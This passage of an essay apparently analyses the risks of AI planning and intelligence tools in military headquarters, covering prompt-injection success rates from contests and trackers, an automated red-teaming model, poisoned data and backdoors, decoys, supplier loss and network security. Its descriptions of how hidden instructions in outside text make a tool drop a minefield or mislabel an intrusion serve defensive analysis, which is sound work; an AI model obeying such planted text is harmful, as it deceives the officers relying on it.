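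Developers have since replaced those models. In late 2026 Gray Swan, the security company that ran the contest, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results. For prompt injection, it reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives figures of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, slightly higher for Anthropic's models, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse than closed ones.

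Even a single model's failure rate against prompt injection depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly through the chat window but on 3.77% of those hidden in outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the failure rate was 20.0%. The lowest figure matters little to a headquarters, because the enemy will not be attacking through its chat window.

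Claude Opus 5 did much better in that Gray Swan test, which used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives its failure rate as 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15. Anthropic also had attackers target the model while it used a web browser, and 3.7% of their attacks succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios when additional safeguards were on. That result is impressive but doesn't prove immunity, because a test of 129 independent scenarios would still record no successful attacks about one time in twenty if the true success rate for attacks were 2.3% per scenario.

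A model's security score can also overstate how well it would resist a better attacker. OpenAI trained an AI system called GPT-Red to find weaknesses in AI models, and it succeeded in 84% of unfamiliar scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers had succeeded in only a small share, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private and uses its attacks to train newer models. One method that had fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time now works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. A hostile intelligence service might build a similar system and would not publish its results.

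The average attack success rate across models remains well above that of the best models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes older and cheaper models, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded when an AI did the grading and 15.4% when fixed rules did. Attacks also made models worse at users' tasks. GPT-4o mini's score for useful work, for example, fell from 77.5% to 62.6%. An army that keeps an old model in service because replacing it takes years may therefore face higher attack success rates than it would with the newest models.

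An attack that rarely works against one headquarters can still be likely to work somewhere in an army. Suppose an enemy has a 2% chance of corrupting the summary in any one headquarters and tries fifty of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If all fifty share one model and read the same document, the chance may be only 2%, but success would deceive all fifty at once.

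An officer who reads a corrupted summary may still catch the error. The contest's rule about concealment matters because an attack that hides itself both creates the error and makes the officer less likely to notice it. The tool may log everything it did, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such logs are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively.

### Planning and intelligence tools

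No public experiment appears to have measured any of these attacks on a military planning tool. COA-GPT, for instance, received the true position of every unit in its test, so the test could not show how it would handle decoys. The civilian success rates are no substitute for such an experiment, because nobody knows how often a staff tool reads hostile text or what its users would do with the result.

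The closest research concerns software that monitors computer networks for intruders. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studies a language model that reads records of network activity, labels each event, writes a summary for a human analyst and recommends a response. The attacker has no password and no access to the internal network. He knows that a language model will probably read the records, but he doesn't know its instructions. The attack succeeds if the model labels the intrusion harmless, leaves it out of the summary or recommends doing nothing.

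The model in that study cannot run commands or delete anything, so the attack works only by misleading the analyst. A tool that summarises intelligence for the brigade is in the same position. It cannot move any boats, but if its summary leaves out the minefield, the staff may send the tanks down the road.

There also appears to be no public record of an enemy corrupting a fielded planning tool by any of these means. Saltini thinks adversaries are probably already working on such attacks, which is a reasonable guess, but she cites no case. Public accounts attribute the Chinese cargo ship incident to a chatbot's mistake and the Minab strike to an outdated database, not to enemy interference.

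The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none has happened, because a victim would have good reason to keep an attack secret and a successful one might look like an ordinary error. Without reported cases, estimates of the danger rest on laboratory results and on what an enemy would want to do.

### Classified networks

Sceptics can point out that the measured attacks hit civilian products that read email and the open web, whereas headquarters keep their most sensitive tools on classified networks. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024) mentions a Microsoft model that the CIA adopted for sensitive data on a system with no outside connection. An outsider cannot email such a model or edit its files, and a hijacked model would have trouble sending secrets out.

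Isolation strongly protects a tool that reads only material written inside the network. The protection weakens once staff bring in copies of news stories, social media posts or captured documents, because these can contain false claims or hidden instructions. Intelligence work depends on such material. Osiris, a CIA tool that thousands of analysts were using in 2024, summarises open-source data. CNN's sources said the chatbot in the cargo ship case had combined public information with secret intercepts.

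Caballero and Jenkins argue that prompt injection matters more when a model has access to classified information, because the model can then leak it. Isolating the model reduces that danger much more than the danger of bad advice. An enemy who wants to change a plan does not need the hijacked tool to send anything back, because the brigade will act on the bad summary.

Isolation leaves two other gaps. A model installed on a classified network keeps what it learned from the public web, including any backdoor. An army that wants to run a model entirely on its own machines may also choose an open-weight one, the type that was generally easier to hijack in Gray Swan's tests. NATO's Maven, for example, can run models from Mistral and Meta, although the rates above are for other developers' models.

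### An attacker's guesswork

An enemy also rarely knows how a staff will use a tool's output. In the prompt injection contest, participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single attack, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The defenders at the bridge would know much less. The brigade might never ask its tool about the river, or its officers might already have chosen the boats.

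A clumsy attempt could also backfire. If the enemy plants a claim that the upstream bank is undefended, hoping to draw the brigade into an ambush, the brigade may arrive before the ambush is ready. The enemy also gets little feedback, because he cannot see the summary and can only watch what the brigade does next.

This objection applies most strongly to poisoned training data, because the attacker would have to guess years ahead which model the brigade will use, which documents its developers will collect and which words will appear in the question. It is weaker against text that a tool looks up during an operation, because by then the enemy knows where the fighting is and can guess what the staff will want to read. Some goals also need little inside knowledge. Making a tool ignore one unit or one stretch of river helps the enemy however the staff uses the summary. In the contest, some general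 strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several developers' models, so an attacker does not always need to know which model the staff uses.

The objection hardly applies to decoys, because the enemy knows roughly what a drone can see and wants the brigade to mistake dummy tanks for real ones, whether software or a lieutenant examines the picture.

### An old practice

Armies deceived enemy planning staffs long before computers. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to persuade German commanders that the main landing in France would come at Calais rather than in Normandy. Intelligence officers learn to expect such tricks and to seek confirmation from a separate source. An AI tool that compares thousands of images might even detect that dummy tanks leave no tracks.

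This reply is largely right about decoys and planted news stories, because the deception is the same whether it targets an analyst or an AI tool. But it can be more effective against a tool. A false story that one sceptical analyst would have discarded can reach every headquarters whose tool searches the same websites. If five sites copy the story, a tool that counts them as five sources will report it with more confidence. War on the Rocks adds that a headquarters that has cut too many of its analysts may become "very efficient at processing a corrupted picture of the battlefield". It also suggests that Chinese headquarters would be inviting targets if they use AI to make up for weak officers.

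Prompt injection has no close equivalent in the deception of people. If a captain found a line in a local newspaper telling him to leave the upstream crossing out of his report, he would disobey it and show it to the colonel as a sign that the enemy was worried about that crossing.

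## Weaknesses in software, networks and suppliers

An enemy who cannot mislead the brigade's planning tool may still be able to break into it or disconnect it. The tool runs on servers, needs passwords and updates, and depends on outside companies and radio links, so it has the same weak points as a bank's payment system or a hospital's patient record system. Attackers usually want to read or alter the data in such systems, or stop the owners from using them.

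In the bridge example, an enemy who reads the staff's files learns that the boats will cross upstream before dawn on the third day. If he can edit the files, he might move the minefield on the brigade's map or change when the artillery opens fire. An enemy outside the system can have a similar effect by corrupting the tool's source material, but an intruder with the right permissions can edit the plan directly. Taking the tool offline may require the least skill. If it goes down just after the enemy blows up the bridge, the staff has to replan without it, and its planning skills may have weakened from disuse.

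### Everything in one place

A planning tool gives better answers when it has the boat requests, scouts' reports and commander's guidance together, so a staff has good reason to combine them. Combining them also makes a theft more revealing. When each staff section keeps its own files, a thief who steals the logistics officer's laptop finds a request for boats but has to guess their purpose. The tool may also store the staff's questions. If an officer asks how fast the river runs upstream at four in the morning, the stored question reveals a possible route and hour before anyone has written a plan.

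If a headquarters spreads its data evenly over ten separate systems, each with a 5% chance of a breach in a given year, its expected loss is 5% of the data (10 × 0.05 × 0.1). Moving everything into one system with the same 5% chance leaves the expected loss unchanged but raises the chance that an enemy gets all the data at once from almost nothing to 5%. The complete set is far more useful to an enemy than a part of it, because preparing an ambush requires knowing the landing site, the timing and the size of the force.

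The case for combining the data is that one system is easier to monitor and repair than ten, some of which may not have been updated in years. If combining the data cuts the chance of a breach from 5% to 1%, the staff loses much less data on average, but it still has to plan for a rare breach that exposes everything.

### The Army's "very high risk" prototype

The US Army is building a combined system of this kind, called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). It replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with data shared at every level from the soldier to the corps, according to DVIDS's *Army leaders*, an Army announcement. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a single interface with more than 40 applications, including planning tools, from over 60 vendors. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a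 prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms, and said it had one working in a field test eight weeks later.

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's authorising official for the prototype, told the Army in an internal memo to treat it as "very high risk". He cited the likelihood of an adversary gaining lasting, undetectable access. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) gives his main findings.

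Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job. A supply clerk's password would have opened the attack plan as well as the supply records. An enemy would have needed only one password and could have looked for the most careless user. AI agents that act on other systems add to this risk, because a fault can do more damage when an agent has wider permissions.

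The prototype also kept no log of what users did. Without logs, headquarters staff who discover an intruder cannot tell whether he copied the crossing plan or only a list of spare parts, so they must either change the plan or risk an ambush.

Chiulli's third concern was that the platform hosted outside applications that the Army had not checked for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Some flagged flaws turn out to be harmless, so these counts do not show how many flaws an attacker could have used. But one serious flaw can be enough to let an attacker take over an application, and if that application can write to the shared data, the attacker can alter the data as well as read it. Chiulli saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", according to Pomerleau's *Army says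 it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and developers had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. This is compatible with the memo's figures, which concern other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone (2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*) that developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks, but he thought one application still had some vulnerabilities.

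None of these replies denied that the prototype had lacked access controls and logs. The memo is therefore strong evidence about the software as it was in September 2025, and it came from an Army official, not a rival company. It is much weaker evidence about the system a year later, but the claims that the problems were quickly fixed come from the people who built and bought the system.

### What later tests found

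The Army tested NGC2 with a whole division in July 2026, in a simulated battle at Fort Irwin. Officials told Axios that by then every application had to pass code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it entered the system, and that the Army excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements. Army Cyber Command had also assessed the platform's defences over the previous year, but Axios does not report the results.

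During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically cut it off while investigators looked into it. That suggests the Army can now see more of what happens on the platform than it could when Chiulli wrote his memo. But a false alarm could deprive staff of a working tool during a battle, and an enemy who learns what triggers the automatic quarantine could set it off deliberately.

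Passwords involve a similar trade-off. An earlier version of the tablet software required soldiers to type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors redesign it so that soldiers could log in once, with other security checks running in the background. The change keeps the software usable under fire, but security depends more on those background checks if the enemy captures a tablet that is already logged in.

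The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently assesses whether systems would work and survive in combat. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no separate entry for NGC2, though NGC2 may still have been tested. Of the 12 systems the office rated for survivability that year, six were survivable, two were partially survivable and four were not, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. The office covers everything from helicopters to missiles, so these figures are not an estimate for planning tools.

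A closer comparison is the Command Post Computing Environment, an older Army product that staffs from battalion to corps use to share a map and plan operations. DOT&E's *Command Post Computing Environment/Tactical Server Infrastructure (CPCE/TSI)* rated it survivable against cyberattack when units used it with trained cyber defence soldiers and their tools. A headquarters without those defenders cannot assume that the rating applies.

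Independent testing of newer systems may be harder to get. GAO (2026), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that in May 2025 the defence secretary ordered DOT&E to cut its workforce and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. GAO found that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

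Meanwhile, the Army is giving more units NGC2. In September 2026, III Armored Corps became the first to replace an older network with it under a new fielding process, according to Lawrence (2026) in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*. The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, MeriTalk reports.

### The order to remove Claude

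A staff can also lose its planning tool without an attack. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was one of the language models installed in Maven. Until shortly before then, it had been the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Manson and Eastland in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk*. People familiar with the matter told them that Claude had become central to American operations against Iran.

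Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and in February Anthropic refused the term. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a later court opinion. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, making the deadline 2 September.

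Federal rules define supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The Pentagon, which gave Anthropic the label, argued that a company that restricts lawful uses of a critical tool inserts itself into the chain of command and puts troops at risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also objected that Anthropic had built its policy preferences into the model, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company's two exceptions concerned broad areas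 of use, not operational decisions.

The public dispute was over contract terms and the model's built-in preferences, and accounts of it mention no hack, stolen password or altered plan. The danger for a planning staff was losing access to the tool, whichever side was right. If a company refuses to support an operation, the staff loses the model for that operation, and if the government bans the company, every staff that uses the model loses it. This can happen even when every supplier is honest. A malicious supplier could do more harm, because whoever updates a model can change how it behaves.

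Replacing a model is slow. "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop," Michael said. The new model needs security approval for the classified network. Developers have to connect it to the platform's data and rewrite instructions they had tailored to the old one. Testers have to measure its flaw rate. Officers may catch fewer of its mistakes until they learn where it goes wrong. In this case the work began during the war with Iran, and the military was still using Claude in that war on the day the Pentagon announced the designation.

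The Pentagon planned to move towards OpenAI's systems, according to The Hans India. Adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil did not complete that move, because the site is separate from Maven. Michael said in early September that the designation still stood, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion about the risk. Anthropic was weighing its options, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The ruling did not establish whether the department had finished replacing Claude.

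### One model behind many headquarters

The order affected so much at once because many staffs relied on the same model. A technical outage or a newly discovered security flaw would also affect many staffs at once. The weapons maker Lockheed Martin expected the designation to have minimal impact on it because it did not depend on a single language-model vendor for any part of its work.

Having many suppliers protects a staff against losing one only if another can do the same job. If sixty companies each supply a different part, the staff has sixty parts that can fail, and an enemy has sixty sets of code to search. NGC2 has some suppliers that can replace each other and some that supply separate parts. Army officials told GAO that using several vendors lets them reconsider their choices as needs change, according to MeriTalk, but a change made over several months would not help a brigade that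 needs a replacement immediately.

A spare model also protects only against failures of the model itself. Suppose a planning tool needs a model, a server, a data platform and a network link, each of which works 99% of the time and fails independently of the others. All four will be working about 96% of the time (0.99⁴), so the tool will be down for an average of 57 minutes a day. If an equally reliable second model can take over instantly, average downtime falls only to about 43 minutes a day, because the other three parts still have no backup.

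### Commercial chatbots and official work

Staff who find the approved tool slow, or lose access to it, may turn to a chatbot on their own phones. What they type goes to a company's servers, outside the military's control. The company may keep it, depending on its terms, and anyone who breaks into the company's systems or the user's account could read it. The headquarters has no log of the exchange, so, like users of the early NGC2 prototype, it cannot tell what an enemy might have seen.

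Officers' questions to an AI system can reveal a plan even if nobody pastes in a secret document. One officer might ask how many soldiers fit in a certain type of boat, another when the moon sets on Thursday, and a third how to recover a vehicle from a muddy riverbank. Each question is harmless on its own, but an enemy who could link all three to the same brigade could guess that it was planning a river crossing and would have a good idea of where to put his reserve.

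GenAI.mil reduces the temptation by giving personnel an approved alternative for everyday work. It helps less with classified planning, which most needs protection. Withdrawing a popular product could lead more people to use their phones instead. Manson and Eastland report that defence personnel favoured the government version of Claude because it was easy to use.

It is hard to know how common the practice is, because a headquarters cannot easily track what people type on personal devices. The Chinese cargo ship case may not be an example, because it is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot.

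### Links that an enemy can jam

A brigade that loses its connection cannot use a tool that runs in a distant data centre. At Fort Irwin, some soldiers temporarily lost parts of NGC2 because of connectivity faults. Others kept whiteboard maps as backups because they were still learning to use the tablets. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the division that tested the system, called it "functional but not optimized".

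NGC2 can send data by satellite, private 5G and ground links, so a jammer that blocks one may not affect the others. This variety helps less if all the links lead to the same data centre and that centre fails.

Average reliability is also a poor guide when an enemy is trying to interrupt the connection. A link that works 99% of the time is down for about 14 minutes a day. Outages caused by bad weather will usually come when the staff can wait, but an enemy with a jammer will try to cause them when the brigade most needs a new plan, just after he has blown up the bridge. Radio transmissions can also reveal the headquarters' location, so the commander may switch off the links even when they work.

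A partial failure can be more dangerous than a complete one. If the screen goes blank, the staff knows it has lost the tool and uses a paper map. But if only incoming reports stop, the tool may keep showing the enemy's reserve where it was two hours ago and propose a crossing based on that position. A model installed on the brigade's own computers would keep running, but its information about the enemy would grow more outdated until the link came back.

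## Safeguards and what each one costs

Most safeguards, like running a model on the brigade's own computers, reduce one risk but take time, require people or weaken protection against another risk. Commanders have little evidence to help them choose. Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment comparing how many flawed plans got through from planning staffs with a safeguard and from those without it.

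### Limiting what a tool may do

CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance when, where and in what circumstances a staff may use a decision-support tool, and that units adjust the tool's settings as conditions change. Such limits could reduce overreliance by keeping staff from using a tool for work it does badly. AI systems tend to fail in situations unlike their training data, and a flexible tool with no defined use can confuse the officers who operate it. At the bridge, the commander might let the staff use one program to schedule the boats and a language model to draft the order, but forbid them to ask either whether the enemy will blow up the bridge.

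Exercises only weakly support this idea. The best DASH-3 tool, which its makers had prepared for one job, did well, and Donovan, a general assistant, did badly. But the two differed in too many other ways to show how a limit would affect either.

Limits also rule out some useful help. The Marine Corps students used their language model more when working outside their specialities, and a short list of permitted tasks might have prevented this use. A written rule will not stop a tired officer from typing a forbidden question into a chatbot that can answer it. Developers can build the limit into the software, but the staff may then be unable to lift it in an emergency.

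CSET proposes training and record-keeping to support the limits. Operators would learn the tool's weaknesses, those involved in lethal operations would take examinations, and units would renew their certification regularly. A "responsible AI officer" in each unit would record the tool's faults and its users' mistakes, much as safety officers record accidents. These records could show how often a tool is wrong in the field, but an enemy who stole them would also learn where it fails. Training and record-keeping also take officers away from other work, and a certificate means less once the supplier has updated the model.

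### Planning before asking the tool

A commander can require the staff to write its own plan before anyone opens the AI tool. If the staff's plan includes a refuelling stop and the tool's does not, the executive officer knows where to look for an error. The rule also protects originality, because the staff has to come up with ideas before seeing the tool's typical ones.

The evidence for requiring a written plan before planners consult AI is indirect. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents committed to an answer before they received advice, and they still changed it in 23% of the rounds with advice. Writing an answer first does not fully protect people from bad advice. It may still help, but the experiment did not test this because no group saw the advice first. In the Army War College's Pacific game, the organisers discouraged the players from using AI at the start, and the players turned to Donovan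 for a solution as soon as they could. That suggests that delaying the use of AI is not enough and the rule has to require a written plan.

This safeguard can use up most of the time the tool would have saved. In a quicker version, one officer would spend half an hour on a one-page sketch listing the main assumptions. The sketch would expose fewer errors than a full plan, but it might be enough for a supply run. The main attack could justify a full plan.

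### Marking where a statement came from

Officials who read the report on the Chinese cargo ship apparently could not tell that its central finding came from a chatbot. A label could have shown them, by naming the model behind each statement, the documents the model used and their dates. In the bridge example, "the enemy has wired the span" might become "a language model inferred from two intercepts on Tuesday that the enemy has wired the span; no scout has seen explosives". A date on the Minab imagery would have shown planners that it was seven years old.

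The Pentagon already has a similar rule for software. An instruction in force since 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires developers to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction does not cover intelligence reports or plans. These are also harder to verify, because a staff cannot test a claim about the enemy's reserve the way a developer can test code by running it.

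Labels would help an officer trace a strange omission back to a document containing a hidden instruction. They would do little against decoys, because a label would correctly cite a drone image of a dummy tank. If nine paragraphs in ten carry the same warning, readers have no reason to look harder at any one of them. Marking only the unconfirmed statements on which the plan depends may work better. Even then, some officers may reject a sound convoy schedule simply because it is labelled as machine-written.

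### A team that attacks the plan

A red team is a group that looks for ways a plan could fail. In war-gaming, the intelligence officer already plays the enemy, but that officer also supplied the staff's picture of the enemy and may repeat its errors. Outsiders have a better chance of noticing a false assumption, an attack the defenders will expect, or a town that nobody has considered.

Suppose the staff catches 20% of flawed plans and the red team catches half of those that remain. Together they catch 60% (1 − 0.8 × 0.5). If both groups rely on the same outdated database, the red team may catch none of the errors that come from it. A second copy of the planning tool may be a poor substitute for people. When Lamparth and colleagues tested older models, the simulated experts almost always agreed with one another, though newer models may simulate disagreement better.

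A red team could also plant errors to measure the staff's catch rate. If it planted 20 and the staff found 14, the best estimate would be 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 48% and 85%. The staff would therefore need many exercises to get a useful estimate. In a real operation, somebody would have to remove the six missed errors before the order went out.

The team needs experienced officers, whom the staff can least spare. It also means more people know the plan and could leak it.

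### Planning without the tools

War on the Rocks argues that a force expecting to fight a capable enemy should assume its data will get worse during the war. A tool that works well in an exercise with good connectivity can become a liability if the staff has lost the habit of planning without it. Regular exercises with the tools switched off help staff maintain their planning skills and prepare for outages.

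A harder exercise would leave the tool on and feed it old or false reports without telling the staff. This would be closer to what an enemy might do and would give officers practice noticing that something is wrong.

Nobody has shown how much unaided practice it takes to keep planning skills. According to Liang (2026), *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would have the Pentagon assess AI's effect "on the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". Unaided exercises take time from practice with AI tools. A staff that runs three of its ten yearly exercises without its AI tool has 30% fewer exercises in which to learn where the tool goes wrong.

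### Fewer staff, but experienced ones

Armies have a good reason to shrink their headquarters: a small staff needs less equipment and gives off fewer radio signals, so it is harder for drones and long-range weapons to find. It can also split up and move more easily. Army planners are already redesigning command posts based on these lessons from Ukraine. If AI collects the data and prepares the briefings, fewer people have to work in places the enemy wants to attack.

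An army that cuts staff could lose the people who would have caught the tool's mistakes. War on the Rocks proposes cutting the most from those who produce information and the least from those with the expertise to challenge it. It also recommends that the Pentagon try the idea in one headquarters first, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

If a section has only one officer who can judge the tool's plans, it has no competent review when that officer is asleep, wounded or elsewhere. If that happens 10% of the time, having two such officers reduces the figure to 1%, provided their absences are independent. A missile that hits the command post could remove both, so they should not always work in the same tent.

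In the longer term, the proposal may reduce the supply of reviewers, because junior officers often learn the work in the information-producing posts it would cut. If a force needs three new reviewers a year and one junior officer in four becomes good enough, it has to train twelve junior officers a year. If it trains only five, it will get one or two reviewers a year. It could give junior officers more exercises instead, but that would use up some of the savings.

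Uneven cuts also cause difficulty. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, warns that teams that depend on one another can fall out of step if some automate much more than others. At the bridge, the intelligence section might revise its estimate every ten minutes while the logistics section updates fuel twice a day. The tool could then combine the enemy's position at noon with the brigade's fuel level at dawn.

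### Where safeguards conflict

A link between the analyst's tool and the official target database might have saved the school in Minab. The Pentagon is now moving towards sharing more data. One memorandum from January 2026 orders it to restructure Advana, its data analytics system, around a "War Data Platform" that gives staffs standardised access to trusted data, according to AFACPO's *January 9 Memoranda Set New Direction for Innovation, Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But each link also lets an intruder reach more data. A partial remedy would be to pass along only a warning. The analyst's tool could have flagged the site as changed in the database without giving every database user access to all the tool's files.

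Running a model locally lets staff keep using it when communications are jammed, and keeps their questions off outside servers. The Navy wants language models and agents on warships that keep working when communications fail, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. But the computers in a ship or a command post usually can't run models as large as those in a data centre, and public sources do not show how much worse the smaller models are at planning. A local model's information also goes out of date while communications are down. If the enemy's reserve was an hour's drive from a bridge at the last report, it could be at the bridge an hour later without the model having any record of the move.

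Training a model on secret material would make it more useful but also more dangerous to lose. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon plans to let AI companies train special versions of their models on classified data. An enemy who captured such a model at a command post might be able to extract some of the secrets by questioning it.

Extra checks slow planning, and the delay grows with the number of plans the staff checks. In DASH-2, the tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. If one officer needs 15 minutes to check each plan, checking the tools' ten plans takes two and a half hours. Writing and checking the three human plans takes about 61 minutes, so the staff with the faster tool finishes later. If that staff checks only three of the tool's plans, it finishes in 45 minutes but gives up most of the options that made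 the tool attractive.

### When an enemy chooses the error

In the earlier example, 6% of plans had a flaw that careful reviewers missed when the tool was mediocre, and only 2.4% had a flaw that trusting reviewers missed when the tool was better. All of those flaws were accidental. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that an enemy plants an error in the tool's plan for the main attack. An accidental flaw that gets through does one unit of harm, and a planted one does ten because the enemy chooses it to do as much damage as possible.

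| | Mediocre tool, careful reviewers | Better tool, trusting reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental flaws that get through | 6% | 2.4% |
| Planted errors that reviewers miss | 20% | 80% |
| Average harm with no enemy interference | 0.06 | 0.024 |
| Average harm with a 10% chance of a planted error | 0.26 | 0.82 |

The better tool now does about three times as much harm as the mediocre one. If the enemy is equally likely to succeed against either tool, the mediocre one becomes preferable once that chance exceeds 0.6%. A tool that is rarely wrong by accident also gives its users little practice in noticing errors.

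A better tool may also be harder to deceive. With these numbers, it would still do less harm overall than the mediocre tool if the enemy's chance of planting an error in it were below about 3%, compared with 10% for the mediocre one. Resistance to attack therefore affects the result much more than a further cut in accidental errors.

The enemy also chooses when to plant a false report. If he does it just before dawn and jams the link to the drones, careful reviewers cannot compare the report with a fresh image. If their catch rate for planted errors falls from 80% to 40%, the average harm with the mediocre tool rises from 0.26 to 0.66, and most of the advantage of careful review disappears. The staff needs a source that jamming cannot block, such as scouts on the riverbank.

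Predictable planning makes the enemy's job easier. If he can guess that the brigade's tool will favour the road, he needs only to corrupt reports about the road. If the staff had also planned its own boat crossing, it would have an alternative that did not depend on those reports.

An attack can do further harm after the staff discovers it. Officers who find one false report do not know how many others are false, and they may have to choose between distrusting all of them and using reports the enemy may have altered. In work on nuclear and other crises between states, CSET warns that discovering a compromised AI system could push leaders who already think a conflict is near towards deliberate escalation, because they no longer know which of their forces they can rely on.

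An enemy may also want to cause an error for its political effect. Senator Ruben Gallego told the Pentagon in a June 2026 letter that adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents in "hastily fielded systems", because an accident could lead other countries to restrict American bases or overflights (Gallego (2026)). He was writing mainly about weapons, but a planning tool that sent a raid to the wrong ship could have a similar effect.

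### What the rules cover

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the Department of Defense's main policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so a program that drafts orders or compares river crossings appears to fall outside it.

Targeting software is a harder case. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should explicitly include software that directs weapons in this way, since people still tend to apply it only to the drone or missile. Even with that change, the definition would not cover a planning tool whose proposals take effect only when a commander approves them.

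The exclusion matters because the directive requires many of the safeguards that planning tools lack. Developers of weapon systems must test them in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents, make their data sources open to audit and monitor whether later changes require new tests. The department's 2020 ethical principles, which the directive repeats, cover all its AI and call for "explicit, well-defined uses". This is a version of CSET's limit on scope, but the principles do not set up an approval procedure for planning tools.

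On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have been made public by early October. The memorandum also calls for contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. A planning staff might therefore be less likely to lose a model because the supplier withdrew it, but could still lose it if the government ended the supplier's contract.

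Congress may regulate planning more directly. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate committee's draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military plans attacks with AI, but it does not specify what that would involve. The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses in the systems it covers. Liang considers its passage uncertain and notes that the House version is less specific.

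Most guidance on protecting AI data is advisory. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and its partners, including Britain's cyber security agency, recommended that organisations track where their data comes from and use digital signatures to detect tampering. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered a file since its owner signed it, but not that the contents were true, so a signed report could still repeat a planted claim about the river's current.

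NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including accountability, traceability and reliability, but they do not cover how a staff should check a plan. Britain's Ministry of Defence went further in November 2024 with Joint Service Publication 936, a directive on dependable AI. It applies to AI across defence, not just weapons, so it should cover planning tools that the American directive leaves out.

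### The case for moving fast

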